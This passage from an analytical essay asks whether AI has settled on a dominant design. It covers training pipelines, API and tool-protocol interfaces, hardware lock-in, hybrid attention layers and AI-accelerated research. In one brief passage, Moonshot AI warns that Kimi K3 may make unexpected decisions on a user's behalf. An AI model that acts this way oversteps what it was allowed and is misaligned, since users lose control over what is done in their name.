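In a 2025 interview, Sutskever raised a different objection to the pipeline. People know far less than a language model when they start a job, and they learn as they work. A very capable AI might likewise be released as a fast learner instead of a finished expert. If a model never stopped learning, it would be hard to say when post-training ended.

Cursor already does a limited version of this. 张 reports that the company tests an updated Composer model every five hours and releases it if it has improved. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said that after several hundred small updates for one customer or task, both training on examples and distillation cause a model to lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so the model forgets less, but it also gains little new knowledge. Millidge added that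 continued training eventually stops improving a model, which is why companies still pretrain new ones.

So far, continual learning looks like post-training that continues after release, with occasional new rounds of pretraining. All three researchers on the podcast expect those rounds to become more frequent. A serious alternative to the pipeline would require a single model that could keep absorbing new knowledge for years without another round of pretraining.

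### Whether a process can be a dominant design

Treating the pipeline as a dominant design also poses a theoretical difficulty, because the pipeline is a production method. In Abernathy and Utterback's account, firms turn to cheaper production once the product's design has settled, so a shared production method results from a dominant design and cannot be the design itself. Anderson and Tushman did count processes, but a cement plant that installs a better kiln still makes the same product. By Clark's distinction, a training pipeline is one of a model's core parts only if it changes the product.

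Choices within the training stages clearly affect what customers experience as features of the product. Moonshot AI warns that K3's answers may become highly unstable if other software fails to return the model's earlier reasoning to it, because K3 always had that reasoning during training. It also warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, which it attributes to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks.

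But different processes can also lead to similar products. DeepSeek took a pretrained model with 32 billion weights and trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another on examples written by R1. The first copy scored 47.0% on a mathematics competition, and the second scored 72.6%. The second copy learned to reason at length without any reinforcement learning of its own.

Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on the first stage, because no one has built a capable language model without pretraining. Broad knowledge and fluent writing presumably come from predicting human text, and a model trained only on rewards would probably lack both. This makes learning from human text a good candidate for a core part. The case for the order of the stages is weaker, because a developer who mixed prediction and rewards throughout training would have abandoned the pipeline but might end up with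 much the same product.

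## The case for the interfaces around the model

When Moonshot AI replaced most of its full-attention layers with linear attention in Kimi K3, companies that used its models could keep sending the same kind of request. Their software depends only on the interface, so a new optimiser or an extra stage of training makes no difference to them either. Everything inside the model could therefore change while the interfaces around it stayed fixed.

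These connections run from the chip to the finished product. AI chips are fastest at matrix multiplication, and developers write networks in frameworks, such as PyTorch, that turn their code into matrix multiplications. Language models take in and produce tokens. Programs use standard formats to call models, and models use other standard formats to call tools.

### Design rules

Kim Clark, who studied the car engine, later worked with the economist Carliss Baldwin on why interfaces last. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, divide a product into hidden and visible modules. Designers can change a hidden module without affecting decisions elsewhere. A visible module contains design rules, which the designers of hidden modules must follow for the parts to work together. The standard connection on IBM's System/360 was a design rule, and the inside of a disk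 drive that plugged into it was a hidden module.

Clark and Baldwin treat the freedom to replace a module as a financial option. Suppose the quality of new versions follows a bell curve centered on the current version, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and designers keep the old version unless a new one is better. One attempt then improves the module by 4 points on average, and the best of five improves it by 11.7. If the effort of each attempt offsets 1 point of improvement, five attempts leave a net gain of 6.7. But if trying a new version means redesigning everything attached to it, and that effort offsets 20 points, even the first attempt isn't worthwhile. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why designers experiment with hidden modules and leave design rules alone.

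An interface can therefore be the most core element of a system, even though it does little itself. The request format came last in the earlier map of an AI system, but it would rank much higher if the map also counted the products that call the model. *The Architecture of Platforms* (Baldwin and Woodard, 2008) argues that a platform's interfaces are even more stable than its core, so whoever controls them controls how the platform develops.

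Not every industry settles on a modular design. Cabigiosu (2018), in *When do modular dominant designs emerge?*, points out that cars and bicycle drivetrains have remained largely integral, meaning that engineers design their parts to suit one another. Cabigiosu argues that modular designs become dominant when the technology is well understood and only moderately complex, but AI models don't fit that description well.

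### The hourglass model

The internet is the best-known example of an interface that stayed fixed while the technologies on both sides of it changed. Applications such as web browsers and email sit above the Internet Protocol, and physical connections such as optical fibre and Wi-Fi sit below it. Nearly all traffic between them has passed through the protocol, mostly in its fourth version, IPv4. A drawing of the number of alternatives at each layer looks like an hourglass, with IPv4 at the narrow waist.

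Akhshabi and Dovrolis, in *The Evolution of Layered Protocol Stacks Leads to an Hourglass-Shaped Architecture*, asked in 2011 whether competition alone could produce this shape. Their simulation starts with ten layers of ten protocols each and follows four rules:

1. New protocols appear at random layers. Each one picks protocols to build on from the layer below, with a probability that falls from 90% for the bottom layer to 10% for the ninth.
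2. A protocol at the top has a value of 1. Any other protocol's value is the sum of the values of the protocols built on it.
3. A protocol faces competition from any other in its layer that shares at least 60% of its users, meaning the protocols built on it.
4. A protocol may die if a competitor is more valuable. If *r* is its value divided by that of its strongest competitor, its chance of dying in that round is e^(−r/(1−r)).

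A protocol with half the value of its strongest competitor has a 37% chance of dying in a given round, but the chance falls to about 0.01% if its value is nine-tenths of the competitor's. When a protocol dies, any protocol that depended only on it dies too.

Akhshabi and Dovrolis ran the simulation 1,000 times, and it usually produced an hourglass with its waist near the sixth layer. Protocols near the top share few users, so they rarely compete. Those near the bottom share almost all their users, so their values are similar and few die. In the middle, each new protocol uses any given candidate about half the time, so luck has the most effect on how many users a protocol gets. A few gain far more users than their competitors and eliminate most of them.

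In most runs, one protocol at the waist lasted for more than half of the 100 rounds, while 90% of the others there lasted fewer than 20. It could still disappear if the layer above grew quickly and the new protocols there built on something else. But in a version where strong incumbents made new entrants less likely, replacing it became practically impossible.

The protocol that survived was often not the best one. When Akhshabi and Dovrolis gave protocols different levels of quality, the longest-lived protocol at the waist ranked in the bottom half for quality in about 30% of runs. Dovrolis told Georgia Tech that such survivors often appeared early and happened to have the right connections. This resembles Arthur's account of lock-in, except that the advantage comes from the products built on a technology.

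The simulation shows that a fixed middle layer can arise without anyone planning it, but it is weaker evidence about why the real internet has this shape. One of the paper's reviewers objected that its authors already knew what answer the model had to produce. Another suggested a simpler explanation, that a global network needs only one system of addresses. According to *Hourglass paper at SIGCOMM ’11* (2011), a blog post from the conference where the authors presented the paper, critics also said that the model did not resemble reality.

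### Which AI interface is the waist

Almost any interface looks like the waist of an hourglass if we draw the diagram around it. Beck (2016) warns against this in *On the Hourglass Model* and offers a more careful test. An interface with fewer guarantees can have more implementations but supports fewer applications, so a good waist has just enough guarantees to support the applications people need.

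In *OpenAI API Is the New IPv4*, Jiang (2026) proposes that the format in which programs send requests to OpenAI's models is the interface that would lock in. Other model providers and most open-source programs for running models accept some version of it, so a company can often change providers without redesigning its product. Engineers can also improve the software and chips behind the interface without breaking the programs that use it.

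This format does well on Beck's test because it specifies so little. A program sends text and gets text back, which transformers, hybrids and diffusion models can all support. The computer architecture group SIGARCH has published a proposal for a stronger interface that would let the calling program restrict the model's choice of each token, so the program could guarantee that the output was valid code. But a diffusion model that fills in many tokens at once would have trouble supporting this, so the stronger interface would favour models that generate text one token at a time.

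A format that guarantees little can also leave out information the provider could use. Jiang explains that an application often knows which parts of a prompt it will reuse, or which requests belong to the same task, but has no standard way to tell the provider. The provider then repeats work it could have stored and reused. The problem is real, though Jiang's project, LMCache, would benefit from a richer format because it makes software for storing and reusing such work.

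The programmer Armin Ronacher doubts that the format will last. In the older style of request, a program resends the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, ten turns mean sending 55,000 tokens in total, and a hundred turns mean sending about 5 million. OpenAI's newer Responses interface can instead store the conversation on OpenAI's servers. *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem* (Ronacher, 2025) argues that each provider now keeps hidden information, such as encrypted reasoning, in an incompatible way. Kimi K3 is a similar case, because its earlier reasoning must be sent back to it. A company that switches models partway through a task can lose information, even if the visible messages look alike.

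OpenAI has recommended the Responses interface for new projects since 2025 but still supports the older format. That is a sign of switching costs, because withdrawing the older format would break many existing products. It also shows that the owner of a standard can introduce a replacement alongside the original.

Tools have their own standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes how the program that runs a model contains an MCP client, which connects to servers that offer data or actions. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) explains that a tool's owner needs to write only one server to reach any compatible model. A standard reduces the software needed to connect 5 model providers to 100 tools from as many as 500 separate pieces to 105.

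*The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* (2026) calls MCP the industry's current stand-in for a narrow waist, though it notes that the protocol doesn't define how tools work internally. OpenAI adopted MCP within months of its release, and Anthropic handed it to a foundation in December 2025. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another rather than replacing MCP. Akhshabi and Dovrolis recommend the same strategy for new protocols, which have a better chance if they start with services the incumbent doesn't offer.

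But MCP was still changing well after companies had adopted it. Its March 2025 version let programs send several messages in one batch, and the June version removed the feature. Translating between two formats is also much easier than re-laying railway track, and AI-written code is making it easier still. Widespread use of MCP is therefore good evidence of a shared standard but weak evidence of lock-in.

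It is also unclear whether these formats are dominant designs. In *What's the tally?*, Sobota, Ortt and colleagues distinguish dominant designs, which emerge from the choices of many firms, from platforms, which particular firms create deliberately. OpenAI's format began as part of its own platform, and rivals then copied it. It seems reasonable to count it as a dominant design from that point, though OpenAI still has more influence over it than anyone else.

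Functions can also move from one side of an interface to the other while the interface stays the same. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, give the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which users told a model to reason step by step. OpenAI then trained o1 to do this by itself. Programs could still send and receive text, but someone who sold software for writing such prompts would have lost much of their business.

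### The business model as the fixed part

Ferràs-Hernández, Nylund and Brem (2023), in *The Emergence of Dominant Designs in Artificial Intelligence*, expected a dominant design in AI to depend on innovation in business models as much as in technology. They expected the winning business model to include AI as a service.

The second prediction has held up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run models on computers they own or rent, and sell access by subscription or by the token. Moonshot AI publishes its models' weights but also sells access. Still, OpenAI had been selling access this way since 2020, so the prediction was fairly safe. Other parts of the business are less settled. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, which had until then relied mainly on subscriptions.

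We also learn little about the product from the phrase "AI as a service", since a company could rent out a transformer, a hybrid or a program written by hand. The arrangement matters here mainly because it hides the model. Customers who download a model have to run its particular layers, but those who rent access see only the interface, so the provider can replace the model behind it. If this arrangement lasts, it will make the interface more stable and the model easier to change.

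### Matrix multiplication and the hardware lottery

At the other end of the system, the interface between networks and chips may be harder to change. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks were at this disadvantage for decades. In 2012, Google researchers used 1,000 machines with ordinary processors to train a network with a billion connections. A year later, another group trained one of similar size on three machines with graphics chips.

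Chips have since become more specialised. NVIDIA's A100, from 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations a second on its matrix-multiplication units at 16-bit precision, but only 19.5 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Lower precision accounts for part of the gap, but a network that cannot use the matrix units still loses most of the chip's speed.

Mamba's designers changed its layer to suit the chip, and the new layer succeeded partly for that reason. The first version, from 2023, updated its summary of earlier text with a calculation that could not use the chip's matrix units. Mamba-2 divided the text into chunks and did most of the work within each chunk by matrix multiplication, which made the core calculation two to eight times as fast. In exchange, the designers accepted a simpler rule for how the layer forgets, with one rate for a whole group of numbers instead of many separate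 rates.

In 2023, Mince, Hooker and colleagues tested how tightly software is tied to particular hardware by moving functions from popular frameworks between types of chip. They found that a framework could lose more than 40% of its key functions, and that many of those that still worked became much slower. A developer who wants to try an unusual chip may therefore have to rewrite a lot of software first.

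A serious rival to matrix multiplication would be the best test of lock-in. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues built language models with up to 2.7 billion weights that replaced matrix multiplication with simpler operations. In the largest layers, every weight was −1, 0 or 1, so those layers only had to add and subtract. The models performed about as well as transformers of the same size, but nobody has shown that this holds for models a thousand times larger. Chips designed for such networks could be much simpler, but companies have little reason to make them before the networks are popular, and developers have little reason to use the networks before the chips exist. A design choice could persist for this reason even if an alternative were as good.

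Rickard, in *The Half-Life of the AI Stack*, takes nearly the opposite view. The lower layers of most software are the oldest, but Rickard thinks AI's infrastructure, including the tools that connect programs to chips, may be the part that changes fastest. Frameworks have changed repeatedly. Theano and Caffe were popular before TensorFlow, many researchers then left TensorFlow for PyTorch, and Google trains its Gemini models with JAX. But all of these frameworks run largely on matrix multiplication, which has remained in use as the frameworks changed.

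### Chips built for one network

Some companies are designing chips for a narrower range of models. In June 2024, the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers, so it cannot run convolutional or recurrent networks. Leaving out the circuits for other networks makes room for more matrix units, and Etched said that a server with eight chips would produce over 500,000 tokens a second from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Etched reportedly raised about $500 million more in January 2026.

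Etched's investors are betting on the transformer as a fixed level, and the success of hybrids makes that bet riskier. A chip that supports only standard attention cannot run Kimi K3, even if most people would call K3 a transformer. The investors therefore need the transformer to survive in a stricter form than Frankle does to win his bet with Rush.

Taalas, another start-up, goes further and builds a single model's weights into the chip. Its first product, announced in February 2026, contains Llama 3.1 8B and produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. Taalas rounded the weights heavily to fit them in, which reduced the quality of the answers. Meta had released the model nineteen months before the announcement, in July 2024.

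A chip like this needs less stability than Sohu in one respect, though it seems to need more overall. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in about two months. If it can do this for any kind of network, its customers need one model to stay useful long enough to repay the cost of the chip, and the next model could have completely different layers. Investment in Taalas is therefore weaker evidence of confidence in the transformer than investment in Etched. Neither company's funding shows that its bet will succeed.

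### How quickly software adapts

Most developers use more general chips, and for them the main obstacle to a new layer is the lack of a fast kernel, the code that carries out the layer's calculations on a chip. A poor kernel can make a good idea look slow, as happened with capsule networks, an alternative to ordinary image networks. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google reported in 2019 that the frameworks of the time had no efficient way to run capsule networks' main operation.

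Writing kernels has become easier since then. Triton, a programming language that OpenAI released in 2021, lets researchers write them without managing every detail of the chip. Songlin Yang and Yu Zhang used it to build Flash Linear Attention, an open library with kernels for many kinds of recurrent layer, including the one in Kimi K3. With FlexAttention, which PyTorch introduced in 2024, a researcher can describe a new variant of attention in a few lines and a compiler produces the kernel. PyTorch reported that these kernels reached about 90% of the speed of a leading hand-written kernel in the forward pass and 85% in the backward pass.

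Within a year, Moonshot AI's prefix-caching software for linear attention had also closed one of the gaps that Sun described at MiniMax. That gap had helped keep MiniMax on full attention, but it was a much smaller obstacle to switching for the next company.

These examples are evidence against the idea that today's frameworks lock developers into the transformer. They are much weaker evidence against lock-in to matrix multiplication, because the fast kernels for recurrent layers also rely on it. A compiler can rearrange a calculation to suit the matrix units only if the calculation allows it. A network that needed a different sequence of small steps for every input would run slowly even with the best compiler, and its inventors would have to persuade someone to build another kind of chip.

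## The case that no level is locked in

Chips, software and interfaces make some changes to AI systems expensive, but developers will pay for them if the gain is large enough. On this view, neural networks, transformers and the training pipeline have lasted because they work, and developers would drop any of them for something better.

The best argument that no level is locked in is that developers regularly start again. New parts of a railway have to fit the older ones, but a developer who pretrains a new model from random weights can redesign every layer at once.

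The rewards for a better design are also large. 봉's *AI 산업의 발전 단계에 대한 진단과 함의* cites an estimate that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. A design that cut that spending by 10% would have saved about $410 million that year, enough to pay for a lot of new software.

봉, who works at a South Korean software policy institute, doubts that AI has a dominant design yet. Most AI patents propose new models or new uses rather than cheaper production. More than three-quarters of venture capital deals in AI in 2025 were early-stage, and the number of companies has not yet fallen as it did among carmakers. 봉 considers the transformer, combined with large-scale pretraining, the strongest candidate and thinks it could settle within two or three years. But the start-up figures are weak evidence that models are still unsettled, because many start-ups build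 products on other companies' models. Murmann and Frenken's theory would predict a lot of this if the model's design had already settled.

### Jones and Altman on the next architecture

Llion Jones helped invent the transformer and now thinks its success has made research too narrow. In a talk reported by VentureBeat, he compared the field to a search algorithm that keeps refining one solution and rarely looks elsewhere. He said researchers assume three or four other groups have the same idea, so they rush out safe papers. Jones recalled that many people were making small improvements to recurrent networks just before the transformer made most of that work seem irrelevant. He fears the same thing is happening again.

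If too few people are looking for a better architecture, nobody will find one, even though developers might switch to it quickly. This is a different problem from lock-in. Jones suggests that more people would be looking if the transformer were worse. If he is right, the transformer may only be the best of the few designs that researchers have tried seriously.

In early 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bet that researchers will find a new architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as an admission that larger models will not be enough. But The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports that Altman also called betting against the scaling of language models "quite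 misguided". The two statements are compatible, since a company could find a better architecture and then scale it up. Altman's bet is weak evidence that such an architecture exists, but it suggests that OpenAI would be willing to replace the transformer.

The gain Altman has in mind would be enormous. Epoch AI analyzed a roughly 20,000-fold improvement in efficiency since LSTMs, most of which came from the transformer and from better rules for scaling models up. An improvement anywhere near that size would outweigh almost any switching cost. Lock-in is more likely to matter when an alternative is only somewhat better.

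### A test for lock-in

To show lock-in, we need an alternative that is at least as good as the established design but developers do not adopt because switching is costly. Suppose a new kind of layer would save a developer $50 million over the life of its next model. If new software and testing would cost $10 million, the developer should switch. If they would cost $80 million, the developer is locked in, because it will keep the old layer even though the new one is better. If the new layer would save nothing, the developer has no reason to switch, so its decision to stay is weak evidence about the cost of switching.

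A delay of a few months is not enough to show lock-in, because developers need time to test a design and plan a large training run. We also can't apply the test to an alternative that nobody has developed far enough to compare. So if Jones is right about how little researchers explore, the industry could pass the test and still be using an inferior design.

### Attention and recurrence at equal compute

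Attention and recurrent layers suit the test well because researchers have trained models that differ in little else. In 2024, Waleffe and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models with 8 billion weights on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. A hybrid with both kinds of layer beat the transformer by 2.65 points on average across twelve standard tests. Purely recurrent models did well on many tasks but were worse than the transformer at copying and at learning from examples in the prompt.

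Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, ran a similar comparison at Moonshot AI. Their models had 48 billion weights, of which about 3 billion were active for each token, and were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the hybrid scored 51.0 and full attention scored 47.2. The hybrid also needed up to 75% less memory for earlier text and, with a million tokens of earlier text, wrote up to six times as fast. Another hybrid, built with an older recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet, scored 47.9, so most of the gain on this test came from the new version of the recurrent layer, not from mixing the two kinds of layer.

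Gated DeltaNet did better in a comparison by the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) took the design of a transformer with 7 billion weights and replaced its sliding-window layers, three-quarters of the total, with Gated DeltaNet. They trained the new model on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched the transformer's score on a general knowledge test after training on 49% fewer tokens. At the end of pretraining, it was ahead in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but behind in programming (17.1 against 19.6). After mid-training it led in both, although the researchers had also changed some of the settings for that stage.

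The same team trained smaller models with different shares of attention. The table gives the average number of bits (lower is better) the models needed to predict each byte of text in mathematics, programming and question-answering tests.

| Share of layers with attention | 60 million weights | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.080 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| 12.5% | 1.082 | 0.721 | 0.675 |
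| 25% | 1.077 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| 50% | 1.093 | 0.724 | 0.674 |
| All | 1.155 | 0.747 | 0.682 |

Hybrids with 25% attention did best at all three sizes, but the differences among the hybrids are small, and models in the same column had slightly different numbers of weights. The choice of recurrent layer mattered more. A 1-billion-weight hybrid with 25% attention that used Mamba-2 instead of Gated DeltaNet scored 0.698, worse than the transformer.

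To predict what would happen in larger models, Merrill and colleagues fitted a formula for the error:

error = E + A ÷ (number of weights)^α + B ÷ (number of tokens)^β

The last term shrinks as a model trains on more text, so a model with a lower B needs less text to reach a given error. When the researchers set both exponents to 0.22, B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. If the other terms were equal, the hybrid would need a little over half as much text as the transformer ((83.7 ÷ 94.9)^(1/0.22) ≈ 0.565).

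They use a more flexible version of the formula to project that a transformer needs 1.3 times as much text as a hybrid at 1 billion weights and 1.9 times as much at 70 billion. The larger size is far outside the range they used to fit the formula. Their 95% confidence interval for the difference in error at a training budget of 10²² operations includes zero. The hybrid's advantage seems real at the sizes they tested, but the projection is unreliable for much larger models.

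### Whether developers adopted the better design

The companies that ran these comparisons quickly adopted the new designs. NVIDIA released its Nemotron-H hybrids within a year of its 2024 study, and Moonshot AI put the new layer into Kimi K3 about nine months after it published *Kimi Linear*. One reason is that the new layer saves memory. According to figures from SGLang, an open-source program for running models, each token adds about 27 kilobytes to K3's memory of earlier text, compared with 105 kilobytes if all 93 layers used full attention. A million tokens therefore take up about 27 gigabytes instead of 105.

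This is good evidence against lock-in to full attention, at least among developers who publish their designs. It is not conclusive, partly because a company that has invested in a new layer is more likely to publish a comparison that favours it, and partly because we don't know what the leading closed laboratories use. MiniMax went back to full attention, but its hybrid had been worse at some kinds of reasoning, so it did not clearly reject a better design.

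Hybrids still contain some attention, but performance explains this more simply than lock-in does, because models with 25% attention slightly outperformed models with none. There is also a theoretical reason to keep some attention. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach cites a proof by Alman and Yu that faster alternatives to attention cannot perform certain tasks that attention can. These tasks involve comparing many items with one another, and the proof assumes a widely believed conjecture about the limits of computation.

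We cannot yet apply the test to gradient descent or pretraining, because neither has a rival that works as well for large language models.

### Converting a trained transformer

Another way to estimate switching costs is to take a trained transformer, replace its attention layers, and measure how much further training it needs. In October 2025, the start-up Manifest AI did this with Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. It replaced every attention layer with a recurrent layer it calls power retention and trained the result, Brumby-14B, for 60 hours on 32 NVIDIA H100 chips. The company put the cost at about $4,000. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the retraining took less than 0.3% of the computing that Alibaba used to pretrain the original.

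Manifest AI reported these scores:

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Brumby-14B |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84 | 88 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 54 | 62 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 75 | 57 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 78 | 71 |
| Harder knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 55 | 36 |

The converted model kept much of the original's ability but lost a third of its score on MMLU-Pro and a quarter on programming. Its improvement in mathematics may have come from the data used for the extra training, so it does not show that power retention is better for mathematics.

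A developer can lose less performance in a conversion by keeping some attention layers. In 2024, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues converted a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights into a Mamba hybrid. The conversion took less than five days on eight chips, and a version that kept a quarter of the attention layers did about as well as the original on chat tests. Switching to sparse attention is a smaller change, and *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) describes a way to convert a full-attention model within a hundred training steps.

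These experiments show that much of what a transformer learns is not tied to its attention layers. They also give researchers a cheap way to try a new layer, which should help with the problem Jones describes. But the full cost of switching is more than $4,000. Manifest AI could spend so little only because Alibaba had already paid for the pretraining, and the figure excludes the work of inventing the layer and writing fast software for it. A company would also need to test the new model for weaknesses before selling it.

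### Whether AI researchers make core changes cheaper

Engineers may need many attempts to change a core part successfully. AI could make each attempt cheaper and redesign the affected parts together. For example, a new kind of layer may need different starting weights, a different optimiser setting, a new kernel and new software for serving customers. Different specialists usually do this work, but a group of AI agents could do all of it at once and fix problems that one change causes elsewhere.

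Automated research has already improved AI systems, but mostly in smaller ways. According to Dubach, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster, which cut the model's training time by 1%. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released AutoResearch, a short program that lets an AI agent edit training code, run a five-minute experiment, keep what works and try again. The agent found about twenty improvements to code that Karpathy had already tuned carefully. Together, they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by 11%. But a five-minute experiment favours changes that help straight away, and a new core design might need hours of adjustment before it did better than the old one.

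The ASI-Arch project, which Liu and colleagues described in 2025, searched for new architectures directly. Its agents proposed designs for linear-attention layers, wrote the code and ran 1,773 experiments, using about 20,000 hours of chip time. They found 106 designs that did better than the human-designed models they started from. But the experiments used very small models, and the agents looked for better versions of a known kind of layer.

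### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The evidence that AI speeds up research as a whole is stronger. The evaluation organisation METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

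Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check how far it applies to experiments with new architectures.

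The assessment also cannot show that core changes have become easier, because the capability index would rise by the same amount whether Anthropic had replaced its attention layers or made a hundred small improvements around them. If AI mainly speeds up small improvements, it could strengthen the established design, as Clark argued of the petrol engine, because a rival would have to catch up with a product that improves faster.

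### The cost of large experiments

Even if AI agents write all the code, someone still has to train the models. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster engineers put more pressure on the supply of chips and power, because they have more ideas to test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that shows the size of this effect:

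rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If AI does the work of nine extra researchers for every human, labour rises tenfold. With the same computing, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast, because 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5. Making progress ten times as fast would also require ten times as much computing. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its research computing as its researchers became more productive, and that counting this expansion separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

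O'Shei mentions informal reports from Anthropic's staff that their productivity had risen twelve-fold. By the formula, that should have made progress almost four times as fast, about double METR's estimate. Staff may be overestimating the gain, or computing power may limit progress more than it does in the formula.

This limit probably hinders core changes more than small ones, because some problems with core changes appear only in large models, as MiniMax found with its hybrid. Pretraining the 7-billion-weight Olmo Hybrid would take about 180,000 hours on a single H100 running at 40% of its top speed, nearly a hundred times as long as Brumby's conversion. AI agents could reduce the number of such runs by predicting results from smaller ones. Merrill and colleagues' formula, for instance, predicted Olmo Hybrid's final error to within 0.3%. But an accurate forecast of average error would not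 have shown MiniMax that its hybrid was bad at a particular kind of reasoning.

AI systems that do research may also favor familiar designs, since they learn from a literature full of transformers. Liu and colleagues traced about half of ASI-Arch's design ideas to published human work and only about a tenth to the system's own originality, and that share fell to about 7% among the best designs. Human researchers also borrow heavily, so this doesn't show that AI is more conservative than they are. AI agents have no careers to advance by publishing safe papers, so a company that wanted more exploration could assign some of them to unusual ideas.

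### Narrower attention in computer science

Some evidence supports Jones's claim that research has become narrower. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked out the ten most distinctive words in each abstract and measured how unequally papers used them each year. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if every word is equally common and approaches 1 if a single word accounts for almost all uses. It stayed fairly flat until 2017, the year the transformer appeared, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years.

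The study also recorded 918,862 cases in which a researcher's main field changed, and 54% of them were moves into AI. The share of computer science papers about AI rose from 40% in 2017 to more than 55% in 2025.

If the transformer is locked in, researchers have to work on it because the software, the funding and the reviewers' expertise favour it. If it is the best design, they have a good reason to choose it freely, since improving a widely used technology helps more people. Either way, more papers will use the same words. The measure also covers all of computer science, so a paper on how doctors use chatbots raises the measured concentration even though it involved no choice of architecture.

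Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient while a design is improving, but worry that it leaves too little variety for the next breakthrough to draw on. The number of people working on alternatives can rise even as their share of the field falls. If a field grows from 1,000 people to 10,000 while that share falls from 10% to 3%, the number rises from 100 to 300. Those 300 may still all be working on similar alternatives, which is closer to what worries Lu and colleagues.

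Following individual ideas would give better evidence about lock-in. The case for lock-in would be stronger if alternatives that matched the transformer in fair comparisons still failed to attract funding or users. But recurrent layers went from a minority interest to most of the layers in Kimi K3 while the field was becoming more concentrated.

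## Do parts keep changing while the higher level stays fixed?

Murmann and Frenken's theory predicts that once an industry has settled a product's core, most innovation moves to the peripheral parts and to the parts inside the larger components. The prediction would be wrong if the parts had stopped changing along with the whole, or if the whole had changed as much as the parts. Many developers publish the designs of their open models, so we can check for both.

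### Six parts since GPT-2

In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka (2025) writes that models from 2024 and 2025 still looked "structurally similar" to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. But developers had replaced most of the parts. The table below tracks six parts, with recent examples from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of model diagrams and specifications.

| Part and what it does | GPT-2 (2019) | DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | Examples from 2026 | What never changed |
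|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position encoding: gives the order of the tokens | Learned numbers for each position | Rotation (RoPE) | None (Kimi K3, July); learned adjustment for distance (Inkling, July) | Nothing |
| Normalisation: keeps numbers in a steady range | LayerNorm before each layer | RMSNorm before each layer | RMSNorm before and after each layer (Domyn Edge, October) | Some rescaling throughout the network |
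| Activation: lets feed-forward layers learn more than straight-line relationships | GELU | SwiGLU | SiTU-GLU (Kimi K3, July) | A simple nonlinear function |
| Attention: moves information between positions | Multi-head | Latent | Mostly recurrent layers (Kimi K3, July); sparse attention (Mistral Large 4, October) | At least some attention, with rare exceptions |
| Feed-forward layers: process each position separately | Dense | Mostly experts, 9 active per token | 896 experts, 16 selected per token (Kimi K3, July) | Feed-forward networks of some kind |
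| Residual connections: carry earlier results past a layer | Simple addition | Simple addition | Four parallel streams (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, September); attention over earlier layers (Kimi K3, July) | A path around the layers |

Most of these replacements made models cheaper to run or easier to train. GPT-2 learned a separate list of numbers for each position and had none beyond position 1,024. RoPE instead rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. If the angle grew by 10 degrees per token, the rotations for tokens 4 and 7 would differ by 30 degrees, as would those for tokens 104 and 107. The relevance score can then reflect the distance between two tokens wherever they are in the text.

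Expert layers let developers add weights without using all of them on every token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion per token, or 5.5%. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion and uses 104 billion, or 3.7%.

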